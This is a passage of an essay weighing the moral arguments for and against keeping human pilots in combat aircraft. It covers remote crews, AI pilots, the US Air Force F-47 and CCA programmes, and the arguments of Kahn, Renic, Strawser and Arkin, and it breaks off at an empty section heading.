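# Human pilots and AI pilots in combat aircraft: the moral case for keeping people in the cockpit, and the case against it

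## Who flies and who fires: the choices air forces now face

For most of the history of air warfare, every combat aircraft carried a pilot who both steered it and released its weapons. Since 2001, crews on the ground have fired missiles from armed drones such as the American Predator over a data link, sometimes from another continent. Air forces are now buying armed jets flown by software with nobody aboard, while still paying for new fighters with a seat for a pilot.

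The moral dispute is about what difference a person in the cockpit makes. Some people hold that having a pilot aboard affects who bears responsibility for a killing, how heavily the decision weighs on whoever makes it, how readily governments go to war, and what the public will accept. Others hold that its main effect is to put the pilot's life at risk.

### Three questions that people run together

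Where the human is, who flies the aircraft, and who decides to fire are three separate questions. Nobody needed to separate them when one pilot in the cockpit both flew the aircraft and decided whether to fire. People still argue about drones as if answering one question answered the others.

Whether a person is aboard an aircraft is a separate question from who flies it and who fires its weapons. A crewed aircraft has at least one person aboard who can fly it or release its weapons, but it may be flown by an AI pilot, which is software that flies and manoeuvres an aircraft. Software has flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights with safety pilots aboard. A remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator has nobody aboard, but a human crew flies it over a data link and chooses every shot.

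Weapons that pick their own targets are older than AI pilots. Israel's Harpy, a small expendable drone that dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives into the radar without further human approval. A bomber's crew could launch a similar weapon without knowing which radar it would hit. Such a device is usually called an autonomous weapon system, which means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI pilot may or may not be part of one, because software can have full control of a jet's flight without any authority over its missiles.

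### Four arrangements and one strike

Most existing and proposed aircraft fit one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the human is | Who flies | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard | In the attacking aircraft | The pilot, with automated help | The pilot |
| Remote crew | At a ground station | The crew, over a data link | The crew |
| Approved release | In another aircraft or on the ground | An AI pilot, under general directions | A person, who approves each release |
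| Autonomous attack | Anywhere; people activate the jet beforehand | An AI pilot | Software, within limits that people set in advance |

The last column of the table is a simplification because it shows only who or what makes the final choice. Even a pilot alone in a cockpit seldom decides alone, since commanders and their lawyers have often picked the target the day before and a controller may have to clear the shot.

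An invented strike illustrates the differences. An air-defence radar that guides missiles against the attacker's aircraft stands on a trailer twenty metres from a country road. A jet is ten seconds from releasing a bomb on the radar when a car comes round the bend. At its present speed, the car will be passing the radar when the bomb lands. Nobody on the attacking side knows who is in the car. If the jet waits a minute, the road will probably be clear, but the radar's crew may use that minute to find the jet and shoot at it, or to switch off and drive away.

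If there is a *pilot aboard*, she sees the car, most likely on a screen through an infrared camera, because a car is a speck to the naked eye at the range from which modern aircraft drop bombs. She can drop the bomb, or turn away and come round again, but a second pass means another minute within reach of missiles that could kill her.

A *remote crew* watches much the same video in a ground station, perhaps a second or two late if it comes by satellite. If they wait, they may lose the aircraft, but neither of them is in danger. If the enemy jams the link, they can't see or fire.

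Under *approved release*, the AI pilot has flown the jet into position, and software has identified the radar and sent a request to a person. Much depends on what comes with the request, which might be live video that clearly shows the car, or a symbol on a map with a box to press. The person may be at a desk, or may be flying a fighter fifty kilometres away with an enemy of her own to worry about. In that case, the person making the decision for the uncrewed jet is herself at risk, though not from this radar.

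Under *autonomous attack*, a commander activated the jet some hours ago and told it, for example, to attack radars of a certain type inside a certain area before noon, and to hold fire if a vehicle is within fifty metres. The software matches the radar's signal against a library, then holds fire if it detects the car and releases the weapon if it doesn't. People decided earlier how to treat vehicles in general, without knowing that this car would come, and nobody makes a decision about this car in particular.

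### What the law asks of the attacker

Two duties in the law of armed conflict apply to the strike in all four arrangements. The first, *distinction*, is the duty to attack only military targets. The radar is plainly a military target, but the car may be carrying a family or the radar's relief crew. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules most fully, requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to presume that he is. So nobody may aim at the car, but distinction alone does not rule out bombing the radar while the car is near it.

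The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The treaty gives no formula for comparing the two. If the radar is the last one guarding an airfield from which bombers take off every night, a commander might lawfully accept a risk to the car. If it is one of thirty and half of them are broken, she probably may not. The treaty also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. The obvious precaution here is to wait a minute, and whether that is feasible depends partly on what the attacker would lose by waiting.

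The two duties require different abilities. Telling a radar from a car takes recognition, which engineers can test in a system, even if it is harder in battle than on a test range. Judging whether destroying the radar justifies destroying the car requires some grasp of how much the radar matters to the whole campaign that day, which the jet's cameras cannot show.

Military and legal writers describe the human role in an attack by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, and *on the loop* if the system can attack by itself but they are watching and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* if nobody can stop the system once it is active. The first three arrangements in the table all put a person in the loop. Autonomous attack puts a person on the loop if there is a working link with somebody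 at the other end, and otherwise leaves everyone out. In the radar strike, a supervisor on the loop would have ten seconds to notice the car, understand that the software had missed it, and press a button.

We can learn from these labels who has control over an attack, but little about whether that person understands it. Someone who approves forty requests an hour from symbols on a map is as much in the loop as a pilot who has studied one target all morning. Many critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, which requires people to understand and direct an attack well enough to be responsible for it.

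### Where the programmes stand in December 2026

The US Air Force is the clearest case, since it is paying for both kinds of aircraft. Its next crewed fighter is Boeing's F-47, which is to replace the F-22 Raptor. In July, Stassis (2026) reported in *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight* that the programme had entered the phase that will produce a small number of test aircraft. The first flight is due in 2028, and the Air Force plans to buy at least 185 F-47s.

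The uncrewed counterpart is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, a semi-autonomous jet meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. There are two models so far, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, which began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, which followed that October. In these names, Y marks a prototype, F a fighter and Q an aircraft without a crew, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft*.

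In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both into production, four months ahead of schedule, and dropped the Y from the production models' names. It did not disclose the contracts' value or how many of each jet it would get, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). In June it expected to buy more than 150 CCA in total by the end of the decade. By October it aimed to have 500 combat-ready CCA by 2032, as part of an eventual fleet of about 1,000, according to Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026). A fleet of that size would have more than five CCA for every F-47, although CCA will accompany other fighters too.

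For now, the Air Force plans to spend more on the crewed F-47 than on CCA, and it does not regard crewed fighters as obsolete. By Stassis's figures, its budget request for fiscal 2027 asked for more than $5 billion for the F-47, compared with $996.5 million to buy CCA and $1.37 billion to continue developing them. The request was the first to include money for buying CCA as well as developing them.

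The Air Force is buying the AI pilot separately from the jet. Six companies hold places in a six-year software contract, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing in the first round. The service plans to choose a main supplier for the first batch of CCA by summer 2027. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, every supplier must build to a common government-owned design standard, so that software from any of the six can move from one airframe to another. The airframe therefore settles very little in the moral argument, because the same FQ-44A could fly next year with a different company's AI pilot, and the rules on who approves its shots are a separate question.

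Three tests in the second half of 2026 show how far the aircraft have come. In July a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a simulated aircraft over the Mojave Desert. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, stressed that the missile was "tracking the target" after launch, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026).

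The U.S. Air Force's official account of the same test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying the test proved that CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person orders the shot and software performs the steps that follow. They would be harder to reconcile if the parameters grew broad enough to cover targets the person had never seen. Approved release would then have become autonomous attack, without any change to the aircraft.

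In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The pilot sent what the Air Force called high-level directives rather than steering the jet, and the jet's own software worked out how to carry them out, flying manoeuvres and performing simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov reports that there was only one YFQ-44A, so the flight is not evidence that one pilot can manage several. An F-22 pilot first controlled a drone from the cockpit in October 2025, using an older General Atomics aircraft, the MQ-20 Avenger, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025). The 2026 flight was the first time an F-22 pilot did this with one of the jets that the Air Force is buying.

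In November the YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120, also over the Mojave and at a digital target, but from an internal weapons bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, points out that the Fury has no such bay and must carry its missiles under its wings, where they make the aircraft easier to detect on radar. Both types were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December alongside the Air Force's existing aircraft, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

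All this is good evidence that the jets can carry a missile, receive an order and launch safely. It is no evidence about cases like the car on the road, because neither missile was fired at a target that someone first had to distinguish from a civilian. Both were air-to-air missiles, and air combat involves comparatively few civilians.

Other countries are also developing uncrewed combat jets, and two of them fired missiles from theirs before the United States did. TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reports that Turkey's Kizilelma launched two air-to-air missiles in December 2025, one of them at a real target drone. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has also fired an AIM-120. In Europe, Britain has announced a programme called Storm Fighter, Airbus and the American firm Kratos have flown their Valkyrie, and General Atomics plans to build versions of its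 jet in Germany, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History*. China paraded several uncrewed combat jets through Beijing in September 2025, though a parade shows little about what their software can do or who would approve their shots.

### Three positions

Most people who have thought about these aircraft hold one of three views. The first is that only a human aboard a combat aircraft should kill with it. The second is that a human must make an informed choice to attack but may do so from anywhere, because her location is a question of tactics. The third is that a machine may decide, provided it complies with distinction and proportionality at least as well as the people it replaces.

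Someone who insists on a human aboard can accept only the first row of the table, so they must object to two decades of Predator strikes as well as to any uncrewed aircraft that follow. Every row but the last is acceptable if the requirement is only a human decision. The October flight is a hard case for the first view, because the F-22's pilot was in the air, and in a war would have been in danger, but was not in the aircraft that would have fired. Whether that is close enough to having a human aboard depends on what the person aboard is supposed to contribute.

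The US Air Force's stated rule for CCA puts it in the second camp, and its order for the crewed F-47 doesn't move it to the first. An air force may want a pilot in the cockpit only because links fail and software is immature, and it could drop the requirement without regret once those problems are solved.

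## The case for a human aboard

In June 2025 seven American B-2 stealth bombers, each with two pilots, flew for 18 hours to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities. The following month a former student of the US Air Force Academy asked in *Keep Maverick in the Cockpit*, published in the conservative American magazine Chronicles, whether the United States could have claimed "a moral victory if machines did the dirty work for us". The writer thought it largely could not. The title refers to the fighter pilot in the *Top Gun* films.

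The writer takes no side on whether the strike on the enrichment plant at Fordow was right, but cares that humans "took the risk and bore the responsibility", and thinks the strike would have looked very different if a drone or a ballistic missile had destroyed the plant. Flying at 500 miles an hour and 30,000 feet, within reach of missiles and at risk of mechanical failure, takes "tremendous courage", the writer says. To link responsibility to risk, the writer cites the French pilot and author Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, who wrote that to be a man is to be responsible, and to feel shame at undeserved misery. The writer believes that a crew that kills from a trailer thousands of miles away, without risking their own lives, shirks much of the responsibility of a soldier. The evidence that such crews feel shame is a film, *Eye in the Sky*, and an opera, *Grounded*, which are better evidence of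 how audiences imagine remote killing than of what crews feel.

The writer says that "mothers do not weep for drone crashes" and expects that nobody will care how a battle between machines turns out until it hurts people. The writer thinks those people will be civilians, because the soldiers, sailors and pilots who used to absorb most of the hardship will no longer be there.

The writer also concedes that if China comes to rely on autonomous machines, sending American pilots against them would be like the Charge of the Light Brigade, the British cavalry's ruinous attack on Russian guns in 1854. The writer therefore ends by proposing treaties that limit autonomous weapons or require human combatants. The essay is mainly a case for all air forces to keep their pilots by agreement, rather than for one to keep them whatever its enemies do.

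The essay combines four claims about risk. Killing in war might be permissible only because the risk is shared. Sharing the risk might also make the person who kills take the killing seriously. A nation might show its commitment to a cause by risking its people, and danger might sustain virtues that armed forces need, such as courage. From here on I will mostly set aside the essay's wording, because others have defended each claim better.

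### The shared-risk argument

Philosophers have worked hardest on the claim about permission. Paul Kahn, a legal philosopher at Yale, gave an influential version of it in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), and the political scientist Sebastian Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, sets out the reasoning at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone is ordinarily murder, unless the killer has a special justification such as self-defence.
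2. Enemy soldiers have usually done nothing to deserve death. They are following orders, and they did not start the war.
3. The justification for killing them therefore cannot be their guilt. It is that soldiers on each side endanger soldiers on the other, so that each kills in self-defence.
4. Soldiers who are in no danger are not defending themselves.
5. Soldiers who can kill without danger have therefore lost the usual justification for killing.

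An argument for cockpits needs one more premise:

6. A crew aboard the aircraft puts the attacking side in danger, and taking the crew out removes that danger.

The argument is appealing partly because it explains why soldiers may not kill prisoners or civilians. Kaempf reasons that unarmed people threaten nobody, so killing them cannot be self-defence. The argument also explains why we don't regard a conscript as a murderer merely because his government was wrong to go to war.

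Kahn leaves room for force without risk, but he concludes that it must become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force. Soldiers may bomb a barracks while the enemy sleeps, but police may not shoot a sleeping suspect. Police also have far less freedom to endanger bystanders. In the radar strike described earlier, a police standard would almost certainly require the attacker to wait for the car to pass.

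M. Shane Riza, a US Air Force colonel who commanded a fighter squadron during the Iraq war, has similar worries. According to the AbeBooks description of his book *Killing Without Heart* (2013), he argues that robotic warfare ends the moral equivalence of combatants, and with it the mutual respect on which people can build a lasting peace. Handley (2013) remarks in a review of the book that a fighter pilot is perhaps the last person one would expect to oppose machines that might save his own life.

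### Kosovo, and other ways of killing from safety

The sixth premise is the easiest to test, because NATO fought an air war in 1999 with crewed aircraft and almost no danger to the crews. Over eleven weeks, its aircraft bombed Serbian forces and other targets in Yugoslavia to stop the repression of Kosovo's Albanians. According to Kaempf, this was the first American war in which no American died in combat, and the only American deaths came from accidents and friendly fire.

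According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, the deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Somalia earlier in the decade had hurt the Clinton administration, which then gave almost absolute priority to avoiding casualties among its own forces. NATO's pilots therefore bombed from above the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire, where they could not identify and hit their targets as accurately as they might have lower down.

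Defenders of keeping pilots aboard can fairly reply that deaths are a poor measure of danger. Serbian missiles brought down two American jets, and both pilots might have died. But the chance of death over Kosovo was still very small. If it was enough to justify killing, it is hard to see why so much should depend on so small a risk. If it was not enough, having a pilot aboard does not provide the justification. NATO's wish to protect its crews also made the bombing less discriminating, so civilians may have borne some of the risk that its pilots avoided.

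The B-2 raises the same difficulty, since it is designed to keep the people below from detecting it in time to shoot. An American submarine also fired cruise missiles at an Iranian nuclear site in the same operation. If the bomber crews' risk gave the strike its moral standing, the missile attack lacked that standing.

The problem also predates aircraft. A hidden sniper may be in no danger from the man he shoots, and an artillery crew may shell an enemy who has no gun that can reach them. Riza calls killing from a greater distance "the oldest dream of the second-oldest profession" in a passage quoted by The Brooklyn Rail (2016).

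### Risk to the force rather than the pilot

The best reply is that the risk need not fall on the person who fires. Neil Renic develops this argument in *Asymmetric Killing* (2020), which Paul Vicars, an Air War College fellow, reviews in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*. Renic uses "structural reciprocal risk" to mean the danger that one fighting force as a whole poses to another. This explains why an army may attack a supply convoy whose drivers could not hurt the attackers, since the convoy sustains a force that can. It also accounts for the sniper, whose own side's infantry are under fire.

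Kaempf's version is also lenient, since it requires only a rough symmetry across the war as a whole. He accepts that perfectly equal wars have hardly ever existed and that every army tries to put the enemy in more danger than itself.

This makes the argument much more plausible, but much less useful as a case for putting a pilot in every combat aircraft. A Predator crew in Nevada who fired at Taliban fighters in 2010 belonged to a force with many soldiers in danger. By Kaempf's figures, 1,961 American military personnel had died in Afghanistan by August 2012. Structural risk was therefore present even though the aircraft was empty, as it would be when an F-22 pilot directs an uncrewed FQ-44A against an enemy that can shoot her down.

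Renic mainly objects to wars fought only with uncrewed aircraft. According to *Asymmetric Killing*, a summary by IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, he is concerned with cases in which one side faces almost no physical danger anywhere in the conflict zone. A campaign of drone strikes in a country where the attacker has no troops might qualify, but a war with China would not, no matter how few pilots took part, because Chinese missiles could hit the airfields and ships the uncrewed jets operated from.

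Vicars doubts that Renic has found an incoherence in the rules of war, even in the case of the one-sided campaign. He thinks the problem is how we classify the violence. Obama administration officials defended strikes on particular people by pointing to the threat that each posed to Americans, which is closer to a justification for policing than for war. If so, we should judge the strikes as policing and leave the rules of war as they are, which is close to Kahn's conclusion. We could then condemn a great many drone strikes without requiring a pilot aboard.

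### Whether the attacker's danger matters at all

The third premise, which treats mutual danger as the source of the licence to kill, faces a deeper objection. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the standard modern defence of the equality of soldiers, supplied a counterexample himself. As *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* recounts, a bank robber shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun. The robber is in mortal danger but still a murderer, because he had no right to rob the bank.

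McMahan mostly rejects Walzer's view that soldiers in an unjust war differ from robbers. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), a review essay on McMahan's book *Killing in War*, describes his long campaign against the idea that all combatants are entitled to kill one another. On his individualist view, people become liable to attack through what they do, above all through their responsibility for an unjust threat, regardless of whether their attacker is in danger.

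The bank case shows that being in danger is not enough to give someone a licence to kill. It isn't necessary either. Suppose the robber is about to shoot a hostage, and a police marksman kills him from behind a wall. The marksman was safe, but he was defending the hostage, and nobody would say he should first have stepped into the open. Similarly, a remote crew that destroys a gun shelling a town is defending the people there, whether or not the gun could hit the crew.

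According to Vicars, Renic answers that individualists rely on structural risk too. They need some reason to regard enemy soldiers as liable to be killed, usually that the soldiers belong to a force that endangers others. If one side is invulnerable, what have the other side's conscripts done to become liable? I think this is the strongest point on Renic's side.

It matters whether the conscripts threaten anybody, but the people they threaten need not be the attackers. In 1999, Serbian forces posed little danger to NATO's pilots but great danger to Kosovo's Albanians.

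Killing a conscript who threatens nobody is wrong, and it would still be wrong if the attacker sent a pilot low enough for him to shoot at her. The attacker would have put her in danger, and choosing to fly within someone's range does not make him morally liable to be killed.

### Taking a killing seriously

A person who might die on a mission may think harder about killing on it, but the evidence on remote crews gives this idea little support so far. War on the Rocks reports a study by Colonel Joseph Campo, who found that earlier experience in crewed aircraft made no statistically significant difference to how Reaper crew members responded emotionally to their first kill. Everyone he compared had killed remotely, so his finding can't show whether they would have felt more in a cockpit.

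Danger can also make a pilot less willing to protect others. The pilot in the radar strike has a strong reason not to come round again for the sake of the car, because a second pass might kill her. She may therefore drop the bomb even if she takes the decision very seriously.

Riza's point about empathy is more persuasive. Sukman (2014), in a review for *Joint Force Quarterly*, presents lack of empathy as the first limit on robots in Riza's account. A person can grasp that she is about to end someone's life, which software cannot do, as far as anyone knows. That is a reason to have a person make the decision, but she can feel empathy without being in the aircraft. The remote crew of a Reaper drone may watch a man for hours before killing him, while a bomber crew over a buried enrichment plant sees nobody.

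### What a nation shows by risking its people

A government that sends pilots into danger shows that it thinks the aim is worth some of their lives, while losing a few machines shows only that it was willing to spend money. Citizens and enemies may both judge from this how much the aim matters to the government. Whether risking pilots also makes governments slower to fight has to be tested against evidence about past decisions.

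As a moral argument, though, this is limited, because a willingness to lose pilots shows only how much a government wants something, and governments have been deeply committed to terrible causes. The signal also depends on real danger, so it weakens as stealth and long-range missiles make crews safer. Soldiers on the ground or sailors within the enemy's reach can send it just as well as pilots.

Riza's hope that shared danger leads to mutual respect, and so to lasting peace, needs more support. The soldiers of the First World War shared appalling danger, but their countries were at war again within 21 years.

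Renic and the Chronicles writer both fear that risk will move to civilians, because an enemy who cannot reach any soldiers may attack whomever he can reach. Vicars replies that the causation may run the other way, since the United States used drones against groups that were already attacking civilians. He sees no reason to think that giving these groups soldiers to shoot at would change their methods. That is a good answer about terrorist groups, but it is less reassuring about a weak state that has so far followed the rules of war. Such a state might see little point in following them if that means it can never hit back. However, a crewed bomber that it cannot detect gives it no more reason to follow them than a drone does.

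### Courage and the military virtues

The case for danger is stronger here, because nobody can show physical courage in complete safety. Peter Olsthoorn, who writes on military ethics, accepts that uncrewed systems make such virtues largely obsolete, but he reports that the dominant view within the military is that using these systems differs little from bombing from a high altitude. Riza wants to return to the ethos of a warrior class.

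It is hard to explain why the cockpit should be the dividing line. Kaempf cites the historian Victor Davis Hanson on Greek warriors who despised Persian archers and javelin throwers for their lack of heroism. The Chronicles writer recalls a soldier who said that it takes far more guts to face an enemy at close range than to push a button and drop a bomb from the sky. Pilots now make much the same complaint about drone crews.

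Preserving courage may also not be a good enough reason to put pilots at risk. We admire firefighters for entering burning buildings, but we would not deny them a robot that could rescue the family inside just to keep them brave. The philosopher Bradley Strawser goes further and argues that commanders have a duty to spare pilots any risk that serves no purpose.

A better defence is that courage helps other people. A brave pilot might make the second pass anyway, and so save whoever is in the car. This is admirable, and an air force that stopped valuing it would be worse for it. But a remote crew could also make the second pass and would risk only the aircraft, so the pilot needs courage here largely because she is aboard.

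Joseph Chapa and David Blair, who know remote warfare at first hand, think the warrior ethos should rest on humility, charity and an understanding of war as a last resort, rather than on danger. They make this proposal in *The Just Warrior Ethos* (2016), a reply to Riza. In a later book on remote warfare, according to NDU Press (2023), Chapa rejects the idea that a "remote warrior" is a contradiction in terms, and defines war as the sometimes justified but always tragic defence of a political community. A person can defend a community, or refuse an unlawful order to attack another, without being aboard the aircraft.

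### Which claims need someone in the aircraft

Empathy and a serious attitude to killing are reasons to have a person make the decision to kill, and they count against autonomous attack far more than against a remote crew. Under the arguments from commitment and structural risk, people must be in danger somewhere in the war, but they could be on a ship, at an airfield or in the F-22 that directs an uncrewed jet. If these arguments work, they count against fighting a whole war by machine, and an air force could satisfy them with many uncrewed aircraft and a few crewed ones.

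Physical courage comes closest to requiring a person aboard, because people can show it only when they are in danger. But a service that wanted to preserve this virtue would need only some of its flying to be dangerous, and it would have to explain to its pilots why that danger was worthwhile in itself.

A rule that whoever kills must personally give the victim a chance to kill in return would forbid the Predator and the uncrewed FQ-44A, but it would also forbid snipers and cruise missiles. It would be hard to reconcile with admiration for a stealth bomber's crew, too.

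## The case for taking people out of the cockpit

The best-known argument for uncrewed combat aircraft is based on a commander's duty to the people he sends into danger. In his 2010 article "Moral Predators", Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that if an air force can achieve a just aim equally well without risking a pilot, it has a duty to do so.

### The principle of unnecessary risk

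Strawser's premise is the *principle of unnecessary risk*, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that neither violates the demands of justice nor makes the world worse. The means must also not expose the person who obeys to a potentially lethal risk, unless that risk helps achieve the goal in a way that nothing safer could.

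Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, lays out the argument as a short proof:

1. If our goal is morally justified, we must keep the risk to our soldiers as low as we can without giving up something more valuable.
2. Sending a drone instead of conventional forces usually lowers that risk.
3. Sending a drone usually gives up nothing more valuable.
4. So we are sometimes obliged to send a drone.

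Jenkins supports the first premise by pointing out that a police department with a bomb-disposal robot would be wrong to send an officer to defuse a bomb by hand. It would still be wrong if the officer volunteered, so a pilot's willingness to fly is a poor answer to Strawser.

The argument concludes only that there is sometimes a duty to use drones. If drones lower the risk in 60 of 100 justified missions, and give up nothing important in 60 of the 100, then at least 20 missions must meet both conditions, but possibly no more than 20. The duty applies only to the missions that meet both, so it does not require taking pilots out of every cockpit.

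### What a pilot aboard would have to add

Under Strawser's principle, a commander may still put a pilot in the aircraft if the pilot helps the mission in a way that nothing safer would. If better data links and software ever made the F-47's pilot unnecessary, the principle would require the US Air Force to fly the aircraft without one.

Anyone who wants to keep a pilot aboard must therefore show what her risk achieves. They can't simply answer that the enemy deserves a chance to shoot back. According to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), Strawser holds that someone fighting for a just cause has no duty to an unjust enemy to accept any minimum amount of risk. The pilot's courage doesn't justify the risk either, unless it helps to win the war or protect someone.

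The duty applies only when the goal is good, so a government fighting an unjust war can't appeal to it and shouldn't be sending anyone to fight at all. This condition will seldom stop an air force from buying drones, because nearly every government believes its own cause is just.

A second condition is that the attacker must not become worse at telling soldiers from civilians. Strawser cited figures suggesting that drones killed far fewer civilians for each combatant killed than conventional forces did, but four years later Jenkins called the question "far from settled". If crewed aircraft turned out to spare more civilians, justice would be a reason to keep pilots in them.

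Strawser also concedes that armed forces should not use drones if studies prove that they make it harder to win over local people, who may regard drones as cowardly. Olsthoorn mentions a Pakistani Taliban commander who claimed that every drone strike brought him three or four suicide bombers. A commander's boast is much weaker evidence than a study, and the families of the dead might have joined him just as readily if a crewed jet had dropped the bomb.

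### Why the argument stops at remote piloting

Strawser defends aircraft with a person in or on the loop. The Other Side of History reports that he recommends a ban on fully autonomous weapons and denies that developing drones must lead to them.

His principle gives little reason to go further anyway. A Predator crew in Nevada is already out of the enemy's reach, so replacing them with software saves no aircrew. In the radar strike, anyone who wants the software to decide whether to bomb while the car is passing needs another argument.

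There is an exception when a capable enemy's jamming makes remote piloting impossible. A commander may then have to choose between a crewed jet and an autonomous one, and Strawser's principle would favour the autonomous jet, provided that it could attack as justly as the pilot. Someone who accepts the principle but wants to keep the decision with a human therefore has to show that software would attack less justly.

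The principle also raises a problem for the arrangement the US Air Force is buying, in which an F-22 pilot directs an uncrewed FQ-44A from nearby. The pilot is still in danger, and Strawser would ask whether she could do the same job from the ground. The risk to her may be justified if flying close keeps the link to the FQ-44A working.

### Whether the risk moves to civilians

Protecting aircrew can put civilians in more danger. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this *risk transfer*, and Olsthoorn's example is Kosovo, where about 500 civilians died while NATO kept its pilots at high altitude. Michael Walzer thinks soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, accepting some risk to themselves if necessary.

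A remote crew can't accept that risk, but Walzer's rule matters mainly because it protects civilians. NATO's pilots flew high to keep themselves safe. With no pilot aboard, a commander can send the aircraft lower and keep it there longer, and Olsthoorn points out that its cameras should then give a better view of who is below. If we refused to use uncrewed aircraft so that pilots could prove their valour, we might put both pilots and villagers at greater risk.

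This argument works well for a Reaper over Afghanistan, where the enemy had little that could shoot it down. It is less convincing for the FQ-44A, a fast jet meant for a war against an enemy with modern air defences. A commander with twenty left, and no more coming this month, may keep them high and far away for much the same reason that NATO did. In the radar strike, he could make the jet wait for the car to pass without risking a pilot's life, but he might not want to risk losing the jet.

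The case for drones also depends on what we compare them with. Suppose that 100 strikes by crewed aircraft kill five civilians, and 100 strikes by uncrewed aircraft kill three. If the number of strikes stays the same, everyone is safer with drones. But if the government launches 300 strikes because it has no pilots to lose, nine civilians die. Olsthoorn accepts a version of this worry, since armed forces have used drones for targeted killings in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where crewed aircraft were out of the question and the alternative to a drone strike was often no strike.

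In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and they think some of these weapons will. They reason from individual rights rather than simply adding up the lives saved and lost. On such a view, a commander can't justify putting a villager in greater danger just because doing so saves several pilots. He would have a much better case if the villager were safer too, or at least no worse off. An air force could meet this demanding standard with an aircraft in one war and fail to meet it with the same aircraft in another.

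### Arkin's machine without fear

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin defends the weapons that Strawser would ban. He thinks they could save civilian lives by breaking the law of war less often than human soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

His first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait, and its commander can sacrifice it if the man has a bomb. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* adds that a human in doubt might be right to lean towards self-defence. We could therefore hold a robot to a stricter rule than would be fair for a person.

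Arkin also argues that engineers can build robots without anger or panic. Under stress, people tend to fit new information into a story they already believe, which he calls "scenario fulfillment". He thinks this may be partly why the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. He says a machine need not have this weakness and could combine information from many sensors faster than any crew.

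Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq for evidence of how people behave. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half said they would report a teammate for unethical behaviour. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

These figures are disturbing, but they come from troops who met Iraqis at checkpoints and in their homes. Fighter pilots have few opportunities to physically abuse anyone. An AI pilot would have to do better than aircrew, whom the survey covers very little. The Vincennes is a closer comparison, because its crew had only minutes to interpret a radar contact and decide what to do. But software can also misinterpret what it detects, and some AI systems ignore objects they don't recognise.

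Arkin's point about self-preservation also does little to justify taking the decision away from people. A remote crew has no more need to protect itself than a robot does, so we could gain most of this benefit by emptying the cockpit and letting people decide remotely. His case for removing the human decision has to rely on his points about anger, stress and speed.

A machine that can hold fire will do so only if its instructions require it. In the radar strike, an AI pilot would not bomb early out of fear, but its commander may still have told it to bomb early for a military reason, that the radar might drive away.

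### What Arkin predicted and what he had shown

Arkin's laboratory had produced test scenarios and a design for software that would keep a robot's use of force within legal limits. He called these steps "very preliminary" and wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the venture would succeed.

Arkin listed several unsolved problems. Someone had to translate the law into rules that a computer could apply in real time, and build sensors and software good enough to tell combatants from civilians. The design also had to make clear who was responsible for what the machine did. An autonomous weapon would need most of this to obey the law, so in 2010 Arkin had only a research programme and a plausible hope. Most public tests of AI pilots since then have measured flying, which was not on his list.

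His prediction is more plausible where there are few civilians and few judgements to make. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, endorses confining them to narrow settings. An air battle far out at sea might be one such setting if the software could reliably recognise an airliner, but a road beside a radar would not be.

### Performance, cost and losses

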